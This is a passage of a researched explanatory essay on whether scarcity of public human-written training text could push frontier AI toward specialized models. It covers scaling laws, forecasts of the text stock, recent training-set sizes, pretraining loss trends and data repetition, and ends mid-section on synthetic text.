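# Would data scarcity push frontier AI toward specialized models, and what would change for oversight

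## What data scarcity and specialized models are

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous body of text to continue whatever text it receives. People wrote most of that training text, and developers gathered much of it from the public internet. Data scarcity is the prospect that developers will run out of this text while they can still afford more computing power. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) expect this to happen between 2026 and 2032.

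A feature by Nicola Jones in Nature (2024) raised the possibility that data scarcity might move the field away from big all-purpose models towards smaller, specialized ones. A general model performs competently over a wide range of unrelated tasks. A domain model is built or adapted for one field, such as medicine or weather. Overseers would face a different evaluation burden with many domain models than with a few general ones. This burden is the total expert time, computation and test design needed to judge whether the models in use are safe.

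### How a model learns

Models read and write tokens, which are short pieces of text. A token averages about 0.8 of an English word, so a 100,000-word book is roughly 125,000 tokens. The data stock is the total amount of usable public human-written text, counted in tokens.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers, often billions of them) to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer is already in the text. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but is awkward to use.

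Post-training covers the later stages of training that turn a base model into something useful. Few developers publish every step of training, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) does so for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The base model with 32 billion parameters was trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens of general text, then a 100-billion-token mix chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering, then another 100 billion tokens to prepare it for long documents. These three stages took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors, while post-training took about nine days.

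Fine-tuning, the simplest kind of post-training, means training a model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a developer fine-tuning a general model on a large collection of radiological images.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and the training program rewards the good ones. When rewards are checkable, a program decides which attempts are good. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the method under the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", gave a fixed reward for a correct answer and zero for anything else. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the final answer with the known one, and for code it can run tests. This helps when data is scarce, because training requires problems and a checker, but nobody has to write out the solutions. In this simple form, the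 method can't be used where no checker exists.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of one or more other models, the teachers. It is inexpensive, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. Because distillation needs a teacher that already exists, it spreads existing abilities more readily than it creates new ones. The teacher's outputs are a type of synthetic data, which is training data that a model has written or rewritten.

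### Why more text and more computation have helped

Developers kept enlarging models and datasets because the gains were predictable. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a loss of 2 means the right token typically got a probability of about 14 percent. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size. A sets how large this term is, and the exponent α sets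 how fast it shrinks as the model grows. B and β do the same for limited data.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations, so on a fixed compute budget a bigger model must be trained on less text. The compute-optimal split between model size and data is the one that gives the lowest loss for that budget. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow in proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this by building Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much compute as the earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests, including by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam.

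The formula's constants have held up less well than the idea behind it. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) noticed that the published formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted both the other two methods in the same paper and the ratio used to train Chinchilla itself. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding added to the error. Their fit was E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2085 and β = 0.366, which gives a ratio of about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tried three ways of counting the original models' parameters and got about 20 each time.

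Training is data-constrained when fresh data runs out before computing power does. With the corrected constants, Chinchilla's loss is 1.974, of which 0.081 is the penalty for its limited size and 0.075 the penalty for its limited data. If the data stays at 1.4 trillion tokens while the model grows, the size penalty shrinks toward zero but the data penalty doesn't change, so the loss never falls below 1.892. Growing both model and data tenfold, which takes a hundred times the computation, would have lowered the loss to 1.886. Villalobos and colleagues did a similar calculation for the whole data stock. They found that growing the model alone can match the gains from up to about a hundred times more computation split between model and data, before the gains level off. Developers could therefore still make some progress after running out of new text, though oversized models are expensive to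 run.

Companies have tended to overtrain their models, meaning they train a smaller model on more data than is compute-optimal. They do this because a smaller model costs less each time someone uses it. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Meta trained Llama 3-70B on ten times the compute-optimal amount of data. Overtraining uses up the supply of text faster.

The formula should be used with caution, especially where data is scarce. It treats size and data as independent, but *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta, 2026) shows that extra data lowers the loss more for a large model than for a small one. The original formula is off by several percent when size and data are badly out of balance. *Skaling* corrects this by raising the sum of the two penalty terms to a power k, fitted from experiments, before adding E. On the largest of the paper's own runs, the correction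 reduced the average prediction error from 5.2 percent to 0.7 percent. The floor of 1.892 is therefore a rough figure. The formula also assumes that the model sees each token about once, and its loss is an average over a broad mix of text, so a developer cannot use it to predict how good a model will be at, say, tax law.

The rule of 20 training tokens per parameter suggests why training a language model from scratch on one field's text is unattractive. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on computer code alone and found nearly the same balance between model size and training data. By this rule, a field with 10 billion tokens of its own text supports a model of about 500 million parameters, 1/64 the size of the larger Olmo 3 model.

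### Four kinds of specialized system

People use "specialized AI" for at least four different things, and the evidence for one often gets quoted in support of another.

A narrow foundation model is trained from scratch on one kind of non-general data, such as protein sequences or weather records. Examples include Evo 2, which was trained on DNA, and ESM3, a protein model. These models have little to do with any shortage of prose, since they weren't trained on it. They are also less narrow than the name suggests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies Evo 2 as general-purpose AI, on the grounds that models that predict structures for diverse classes of molecules can be adapted to many tasks.

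A derivative is a general model further trained on one domain's data. Ettinger and colleagues made several from a single Olmo 3 base model with 7 billion parameters, training one by reinforcement learning on only mathematics problems and another on only coding problems. They wanted to study how pretraining data affects reinforcement learning, but they used the ordinary method for making a derivative. A derivative keeps much of what the original model learned from general text, so Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, still class a fine-tuned general model as general-purpose, though they concede that the field has no agreed vocabulary for these distinctions.

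A specialist branch is a copy of a base model trained on one domain during development. It resembles a specialized model at that stage, but it is meant to be merged back into a single model. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes separate specialists for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, followed by a distillation stage in which more than ten teachers train the one student model that users get.

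The last kind is a product that combines a general model with retrieval and tools. Retrieval means looking up relevant documents and giving them to the model before it answers. OpenScholar, for instance, searches a collection of scientific papers and uses a language model to write an answer from the passages it finds. Much of such a product's specialization can come from the document collection and the surrounding software, with little or no change to the model's parameters. More elaborate products add an orchestrator, which splits a task and sends the parts to other models or tools.

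One more use of the word causes trouble. Many large models, DeepSeek-V4 among them, have a design called mixture of experts, and the "experts" in it are parts of one network. In each layer a small component called a router scores the available experts for the token at hand and sends the token to a few of them. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 384 such experts per layer, plus one that every token passes through, and the router picks six of the 384. Only 49 billion of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters work on any one token, which saves a lot of computation. (DeepSeek's paper calls its specialist branches "experts" as well, which does not help.)

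In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) found that the experts in two open models specialize only weakly by subject. For each expert, they took the 20 features of the text that best predicted when the router would choose it, and sorted those features by meaning. If an expert were devoted to one subject, such as medicine or law, all 20 should have been in a single group. They fell into about 11 groups on average, against roughly 17 expected by chance, so most of what an expert handles is unrelated. Lasy and colleagues suggest that unrelated topics share an expert well because they rarely come up together and so do not interfere. Earlier work reviewed in *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) also suggests that experts in general models are not devoted to single subjects, although some early multilingual models did have experts that favoured particular languages.

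### The prediction as a chain

The claim that data scarcity will push developers towards specialized models is really four claims:

1. Public human-written text runs short.
2. The substitutes for it do not restore broad gains.
3. Domain data then gives the best return on further effort.
4. Developers capture that return best in separate models.

Any of these premises can be false while the others are true. The supply of text might last longer than forecast, or developers might learn to need less of it. On the second premise, Villalobos and colleagues wrote in 2024 that synthetic data had reliably helped only in fairly narrow areas such as mathematics and coding. That judgment is now more than two years old, and developers have since been trying to extend the approach to other areas. *DeepSeek-V4*, for example, describes a model that grades attempts against written criteria on tasks where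 no simple check exists.

The people Nature quoted disagreed about the third premise. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University thought that people worried about data running out were overlooking untapped information in health care, the environment and education. Villalobos doubted that specialized scientific datasets would do much for language models. Even if Li is right, one large general model could, at least in principle, absorb all that information as well as fifty small ones, in which case the third premise would hold but the fourth would fail. DeepSeek's method produces roughly that outcome by training specialist models separately and then releasing a single model.

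A chain of premises like this is less likely to hold than it seems. If each of the four premises has a 70 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has a 24 percent chance.

The chance of a world with many narrow models is higher than that, because data scarcity is not the only possible cause. Gartner (2025), a consultancy, predicted that by 2027 organizations would use small task-specific models at least three times as much as general language models. It cited accuracy on business tasks, speed and running costs, not a shortage of training text. Law could also encourage narrow models. The European Union's AI Act puts distinct obligations on providers of general-purpose models, which gives developers some reason to build models that fall outside the definition. An increase in narrow models would therefore not be enough to show that training text had run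 out.

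## When public text for training runs out

The first premise, that public human-written text will run short, rests largely on one study. Villalobos and colleagues at the forecasting group Epoch AI estimate the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They project that developers will have used all of it by some point between 2026 and 2032, an 80 percent interval. The date depends more on how fast training sets grow than on how much text exists, and the developers who publish their figures have been expanding theirs more slowly than the forecast assumed.

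### Counting the web

Nobody has a full list of web pages, so Villalobos and colleagues estimated the size of Google's index from its search results. They searched for 100 words whose frequency in ordinary web text they knew and noted how many results Google reported for each. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index holds about 250 billion pages. Their median estimate was that size, with a 95 percent interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. The method is crude, since Google's ordinary search page shows about half as many results for the same words as the programming interface they used.

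Villalobos and colleagues estimated page length from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that most open training sets draw on. An average page there has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about 4 bytes. The central values give 250 billion pages × 7,000 / 4, or roughly 440 trillion tokens. They also ran the calculation many times with values drawn from the range for each input, and got a median of 510 trillion.

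Villalobos and colleagues adjust this raw figure for quality and repetition to estimate the usable stock. Filtering experiments led them to think that between 10 and 40 percent of web text was worth training on. Taking 20 percent leaves about 100 trillion tokens. Developers can also train on the same text several times, with diminishing benefit, so the estimate lets repetition multiply the stock by up to five. The figure of 300 trillion therefore represents roughly 100 trillion distinct tokens plus the added value of training on them repeatedly. This matters for comparisons with real training sets, because some developers publish the number of distinct tokens and others publish the number processed in training, including repeats.

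They also estimated that internet users uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024, and about 3,100 trillion over the whole history of the internet. The total includes closed platforms that search engines can't index, so it is an upper limit on the amount of public text.

### When demand catches up

Villalobos and colleagues looked at about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024 and found that training sets had grown 2.4-fold a year. The largest set in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens. At that rate, the largest set would reach 300 trillion tokens 3.9 years later, in 2028, which is their median date.

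By the same arithmetic, a very uncertain stock still gives a fairly narrow range of dates. With 100 trillion tokens the date would be 2026, and with 1,000 trillion it would be 2029. A tenfold difference in supply moves the date by 2.6 years, and a doubling moves it by less than ten months. The later years in the forecast come mostly from the possibility that growth slows. To allow for this, Villalobos and colleagues gave half the weight to a second projection in which training sets grow only as fast as computing power allows, given limits on chips, electricity and money.

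A training run takes C = 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, N = D/20, so C = 0.3D². Using up a stock of 300 trillion tokens would therefore take a model with 15 trillion parameters and 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations. Villalobos and colleagues give 5 × 10²⁸ because their central case for 2028 has about 400 trillion tokens, and the computation rises with the square of the data.

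Overtraining brings forward the date when public text runs out. Overtraining by a factor of five means using 100 tokens per parameter instead of 20. For the same amount of computation, the developer then needs √5, or about 2.2, times as much text. Growth of 2.2 times takes a little under a year, so the text runs out that much sooner. Overtraining by a factor of 100 requires ten times as much text, which brings the date forward by the same 2.6 years as before.

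| Overtraining | Tokens per parameter | Parameters for 300 trillion tokens | Operations | Stock fully used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 2028 |
| 5 times | 100 | 3 trillion | 5.4 × 10²⁷ | 2027 |
| 100 times | 2,000 | 150 billion | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 2025 |

Even the extreme case could make commercial sense. Villalobos and colleagues built a simple model of a developer's revenue and costs, in which overtraining by a factor of 100 gave the highest profit under some assumptions about customer demand.

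### A forecast that has already moved once

In 2022 the same project predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. It counted about 10 trillion tokens of such text, roughly half from the web and half from curated collections such as books and scientific papers. Researchers then showed that carefully filtered web text can train better models than curated collections do. Because web text is far more plentiful, this raised the estimate about fivefold. Others showed that a model can train on the same text several times without much loss, which multiplied the estimate by another two to five. Together, these findings raised it to between 100 trillion and 250 trillion tokens.

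The 2022 forecast predicted demand quite well. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, more than the forecast's estimate of the entire supply of good text. The forecast was wrong about which text counts as good, which depends on technique as much as on what people have written and could change again. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) suggests that large models have enough spare capacity to learn from text that would only hinder a small one. If so, the usable share of the web might be higher than 10 to 40 percent for the models that need the most text.

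Researchers still rely on the Epoch AI projection. For example, *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites it as a reason to look for training methods that help models learn more from each token.

### What developers have used since

DeepSeek trained the larger *DeepSeek-V4* model on 33 trillion tokens and the smaller one on 32 trillion. Other recent training sets are smaller. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports about 27 trillion tokens, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 23.8 trillion. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from a Japanese project, gives a target of about 20 trillion for the first phase of pretraining. Two models with a strong focus on Korean used less. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion tokens, and the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports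 8.2 trillion, some of them synthetic.

These numbers are well below the forecast's trend. Starting from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in 2024, growth of 2.4-fold a year would have given about 86 trillion by 2026. An increase to 33 trillion over those two years is only about 1.5-fold a year. If that pace continued, a training set would reach 300 trillion tokens in 2031 or 2032, or in late 2028 if growth returned to 2.4-fold.

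Slower growth in training data would also be consistent with hardware trends. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the largest training runs grew at that rate and stayed compute-optimal, their data would grow by only √2.5, or about 1.6-fold, a year. Sustaining 2.4-fold annual growth in data would require computation to grow nearly sixfold a year.

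The leading American labs don't publish the size of their training sets, which leaves a big gap in this evidence. Patel and Han mention "hundreds of trillions of tokens" of pretraining data in passing, while comparing frontier training to a container ship. This is weak evidence, but if the figure is right, some labs are already near the limit.

Developers who depend on open data may also reach a limit below 300 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Common Crawl holds about 130 trillion raw tokens, a quarter of the indexed web. Keeping 20 percent of those leaves 26 trillion distinct tokens. Beam's 23.8 trillion training tokens came from 13.7 trillion distinct ones, so its developers were already repeating some of their data. Motif 3 drew on the same pool, with about 70 percent of its training text coming from Nemotron, a set of open corpora from the chipmaker Nvidia.

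It is hard to say how overtrained these models are, because the answer depends on which parameters are counted. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model was trained on about 21 tokens for each of its 1.6 trillion parameters, almost exactly the compute-optimal ratio. If only the 49 billion parameters used for any one token are counted, the ratio is about 670, which would be overtraining by a factor of more than 30. The forecast assumed models that use every parameter for every token, so its dates for overtrained models don't apply directly to these models.

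### Whether pretraining has stopped paying

If the leading labs had run out of useful text and found no substitute, their base models should have stopped getting better at prediction. Outsiders couldn't check this until November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's measurements of log-perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Log-perplexity is another name for the loss, as *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains.

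Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) wrote *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. They analysed OpenAI's log-perplexity measurements of 13 models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. This means the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2 percent a year in the earlier period and about 17 percent a year in the later one.

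Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same score, though they were almost three years apart. OpenAI's products improved greatly in that time, so most of the gain must have come from post-training. Similarly, Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, with much of the difference due to reinforcement learning. A developer can therefore go for years without much progress in pretraining and still release much better general models. Whatever kept the pretraining results flat, this weakens the prediction that data scarcity leads to specialization.

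A shortage of text probably did not cause it. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, so in 2026 it was catching up. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on public remarks and industry reporting about what happened inside OpenAI. Anthropic's loss has been falling too, according to the curve its chief science officer published in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

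OpenAI measured its curve on text from its own codebase, which is an important limitation here. Synthetic data works best where a program can check it, as with code, so prediction of code could keep improving even if prediction of text about history or law had stalled. The test set is also small, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which might distort the comparison. So although the measurements are strong evidence that pretraining still improves models, they are weak evidence that ordinary human text is plentiful.

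Efficiency gains could make the supply of text last longer. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a training recipe that matched DeepSeek's larger base model on private code, research papers and worked mathematics with about a fiftieth of the computation. If a developer made that saving by shrinking the model and the data in equal proportion, it would need only about a seventh as much text.

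Patel and Han found that past efficiency gains had come mostly from data. They trained small models using different combinations of each year's published training recipe and best public text collection from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better models by a factor of 3.7. The oldest collection had about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to, while the newest drew on crawls of the whole web with much better filtering. Developers can't repeat the move from Reddit links to the whole web. Patel and Han think progress could stall if synthetic data turns out to be a poor substitute. Their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ operations, however, and careful filtering may matter less for big models.

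### What shrinks the supply and what enlarges it

The estimate of 300 trillion tokens includes text that developers are not allowed to use. A website's owner can use a file named robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, though crawlers can ignore it. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that publishers have been adding bans on AI training. A publisher that blocks crawlers can still license its text for a fee, which large companies can afford more easily than universities.

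Court rulings also affect which text developers can use. In June 2025 a US federal judge ruled in Bartz v. Anthropic that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. Under a rule like the judge's, developers could still train on books they buy.

A much stricter rule would allow only text that is in the public domain or under an open licence. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that the Pile, a popular open training set, went offline after criticism that it contained copyrighted books. Its replacement, the Common Pile, has 8 terabytes of text that such a rule would allow. At 4 bytes per token, this is about 2 trillion tokens, the same size as another collection that aims to exclude proprietary text. DeepSeek's training run used 16 times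 as many tokens. Strict copyright rules could therefore cause a severe shortage long before developers had used up the text on the web.

The web is also filling up with model-written text, which Villalobos and colleagues left out of their count of what people produce. Filtering can remove some of it, but developers will find it harder to tell how much of a new crawl was written by people.

Private text is the most obvious additional source. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that closed platforms such as Facebook and messaging services such as WhatsApp each hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens, and that using all of it would delay the shortage by about a year and a half. They doubted that anyone could use all of it. Users wrote this text without expecting a company to train on it, the quality is probably low, and rival companies hold separate pieces, which gives each of them some power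 of its own.

Images and video add less than their size suggests. Villalobos and colleagues estimated about 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion of video, counting 30 tokens for each image or second of video. Demand that grows 2.4-fold a year would quickly use up even that. Astronomy and genomics have perhaps 10¹⁸ tokens between them, a thousand times the stock of text. But this data is noisy and repetitive, and nobody knows how much a language model would learn from it. It is better suited to narrow foundation models.

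### Scarce in some places and plentiful in others

A single worldwide total of public text leaves out most of what matters for specialization. If every kind of text ran short at the same time, a developer would have no particular reason to specialize in one field. The case for specialized models depends on some kinds of text being scarce and valuable while ordinary text is still easy to get.

Chinese is the best-known example. Stan cites W3Techs, a tracking service, which puts Chinese at 1.3 percent of web content, against 49 percent for English, 6 percent for Spanish and 5 percent for Japanese. At 1.3 percent, Chinese would make up about 6.6 trillion of the 510 trillion tokens in the raw stock, and keeping a fifth of that leaves 1.3 trillion. This is very rough, since estimates of the English share range from 20 to 59 percent and the Chinese share could also be far off. Still, it is a tiny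 amount for a language with more than a billion speakers.

Public Chinese text is limited because much of what Chinese people write is on platforms such as WeChat and Douyin, which don't share data with outside developers. In June 2026, China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build validated training datasets by 2028 for fields including manufacturing, energy, health care, finance and agriculture. Organizing the datasets by industry might help Chinese companies build domain models, but a developer could also train one general model on all of them.

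So far, the shortage of Chinese text has not pushed China's leading developers away from general models. DeepSeek trained on 33 trillion tokens, about 25 times the rough estimate of usable Chinese text. Unless that estimate is badly wrong, most of the training data must have been in other languages, code or repeated text. The model still beat other leading open models on a Chinese test of factual knowledge, so abundant text in one language seems to partly make up for a shortage in another.

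For smaller languages the limit is much tighter. *Arkios* (2026) describes a model for English and Nepali with about a billion parameters. It was trained on all the public Nepali text that was practical to use, which came to 4.18 billion tokens. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model of about 200 million parameters. For Nepali, the data ran out years ago, and the response was again to train one model on both languages, repeating the Nepali text and mixing it with a much larger amount of English. The paper predicts that a bigger model trained on the same text would improve mainly in English. Many other languages are probably in the same position. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that the open FineWeb corpus has over 15 trillion tokens of English, while its sister corpus has 3 trillion words spread over 1,868 combinations of language and script.

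Subjects differ in the same way. Beam's developers trained on their code 2.3 times on average and their science and technical text 2.1 times, but they used only about 70 percent of their web text in languages other than English. Evidently they thought repeating good technical material was more useful than adding the rest of that web text. This slightly supports the third premise, that scarce domain data gives the best return, though Beam itself is one model trained on all these kinds of text.

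Some fields have little public text to repeat. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, argues that the web is mostly everyday talk and entertainment and has little on medicine, law and precision manufacturing. Companies now sell data to fill these gaps. The article describes how the data company Snorkel AI worked with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center to identify patients with a particular type of cancer from their records. Clinical experts wrote eight classification rules and refined them against 3,200 records that experts had labelled by hand. The resulting model classified patients with 93 percent accuracy.

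Paying people to produce data makes much more sense for one field than for the whole web. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would write 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. That would less than double the stock. A thousand people working at the same rate would write 7 billion words, or almost 9 billion tokens, about twice all the Nepali text that the Arkios researchers could find. Doctors and engineers would write far more slowly, but in a field with almost no public text, they wouldn't need to write nearly as much.

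## Repeated text, synthetic text and practice with checkable answers

Developers who run short of fresh text can train on the same text again, have a model rewrite it, or let the model practise on problems whose answers a program can check. Data scarcity would favour specialized models only if these substitutes worked in a few fields and failed in most others. Repetition helps with any kind of text, but only up to a limit, which may be quite low for large models. Rewriting has a similar limit and has helped most with mathematics and code. Practice with checkable answers needs very little text, but it is hard to set up in fields where no program can check them.

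### Training on the same text again

Most early large language models were trained on each document once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) tested the value of further passes in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* by training more than 400 models, some for as many as 1,500 passes over the same data. They found that the first few passes were nearly as good as fresh text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion.

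They summarized the results in a formula for the effective amount of data:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, and R is the number of passes after the first. D′ is the amount of fresh text with the same effect, and it replaces D in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for the loss. The constant R* controls how quickly repeated text loses its value. Muennighoff and colleagues estimate it at about 15, so the first repeats are worth almost as much as new text, while a repeat after 15 others is worth about 37 percent as much.

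Suppose a developer has 1 trillion distinct tokens. After four passes, R is 3 and D′ is 1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−0.2)), or about 3.7 trillion. After 40 passes, D′ is about 15 trillion, so ten times as much computation yields four times as much effective text. D′ cannot exceed 16 trillion, however many passes the developer makes.

These factors apply to the roughly 100 trillion distinct tokens in the stock estimate, not to the full 300 trillion, which already counts repetition. Four passes over the distinct tokens would be equivalent to about 370 trillion tokens, close to the published figure.

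In this formula, extra passes can stop helping but can never make the model worse. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledged that real models sometimes do get worse. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied this more closely in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text and found that after enough passes, the loss on new text started to rise. This is overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training text instead of learning patterns that hold elsewhere.

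The usual remedy is weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly towards zero at every update, so the model tends to keep only the patterns that the data keeps reinforcing. Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed about 30 times the standard amount. With that much weight decay, the loss kept falling as they made the models bigger, even at 140 times the compute-optimal size for so little text.

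Kim and colleagues got even better results with ensembles. To build an ensemble, a developer trains several models separately on the same data, each with a different random start and order of documents, then averages their predictions. Each model picks up somewhat different patterns. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each reached a lower loss than the researchers estimated for a single model of unlimited size.

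They estimate that an ensemble of infinitely many, infinitely large models would reach a loss that the ordinary recipe could match only with 5.17 times as much text. This is an extrapolation, since nobody can train such an ensemble. The best ensemble they trained had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, and the ordinary recipe would need 3.75 times as much text to match it. Running an ensemble also takes a lot of compute, but distillation avoids most of that. A single student model, trained on the original text plus text generated by an ensemble of eight, was an eighth of the ensemble's size and kept 83 percent of its gain.

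The savings are large, but the experiment was tiny. Two hundred million tokens is about 1,600 books, and DeepSeek's training run was more than 160,000 times larger. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens and saw similar savings, which is encouraging, but applying the result to a run the size of DeepSeek's would still be a very large extrapolation.

### What the 2026 scaling laws change

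Researchers spent much of 2026 working out when repetition turns harmful. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, count repeated tokens at full value and then add a penalty for overfitting. The simplest version of their formula is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

The last term is new. It grows with every extra pass, and faster when the model is large compared with the amount of distinct text. P is a constant fitted from experiments. Past some point, the penalty from another pass outweighs the benefit, and a developer with spare computation should use a bigger model instead.

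Lovelace and colleagues tested this advice with 500 million distinct tokens and a fixed compute budget. They used three formulas to choose the model size and the number of passes over the data, then compared the resulting perplexities (e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better). Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gave 700 million parameters and ten passes, with a perplexity of 20.4. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula gave 950 million parameters and seven passes, with a perplexity of 19.3. A more detailed version of the new formula gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, with a perplexity of 17.7.

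They also found that strong weight decay cuts P by about 70 percent. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to R to zero gives a best total number of passes proportional to P^(−1/(1+β)). With β at 0.366, a 70 percent cut in P raises that number about 2.4-fold, if nothing else changes. How often a developer can reuse text therefore depends heavily on the training recipe.

In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) improved the recipe further, raising the best number of passes from 8 to 32 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Min used smaller batches, together with changes such as cutting the documents into new sequences on every pass. A model updates its parameters after each batch of text, and smaller batches give noisier updates, which seem to discourage memorization. But they also require many more updates, which have to happen one after another, so adding processors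 can speed up training only to a limited extent. Min extrapolates that a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion distinct tokens could need more than 20 years of training to get the full benefit.

Studies disagree about whether a model can be too large for its data. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, fitted a formula in which, for any amount of data, results get worse beyond a certain model size, even with unlimited training. Kim and colleagues saw no such turning point, probably because they chose a new weight decay for each model size, while Bryant and Liu's formula assumes a fixed recipe. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tuned the recipe for each size and still found that a shortage of text hurts large models more than small ones. They recovered some of the lost performance by hiding random tokens in the input during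 part of the training, which helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text.

The most pessimistic result for frontier developers comes from Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*. They kept the shape of Muennighoff and colleagues' formula but let R* vary with the size of the model and the amount of text per parameter. R* is also the most extra text that repetition can ever be worth, as a multiple of the original. They fitted the same formula to paraphrasing, in which a model rewords each document. At 20 distinct tokens per parameter, their constants give roughly these limits:

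| Parameters | Most that repetition can add | Most that paraphrasing can add |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 8 times the original text | 7 times |
| 600 million | 4 times | 0.7 times |
| 7 billion | 1.5 times | 0.03 times |
| 70 billion | 0.6 times | almost nothing |

Qin and colleagues trained no model larger than 600 million parameters, so the last two rows are extrapolations, and the constants are very uncertain. They also kept the batch size fixed, which, given Min's results, probably understates how much repetition can help. Still, if the trend is roughly right, the stock estimate's allowance for repetition is too large for the models that need the most text. Small models would also gain the most from repeated text, which slightly strengthens the case for specialization.

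### Rewriting text

Synthetic text for pretraining comes in two main kinds. The first is rephrasing, in which a model rewrites a real document in another form, such as a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. The facts still come from the document. The second is text that a model writes mostly from what it already knows, such as a textbook chapter on a given subject.

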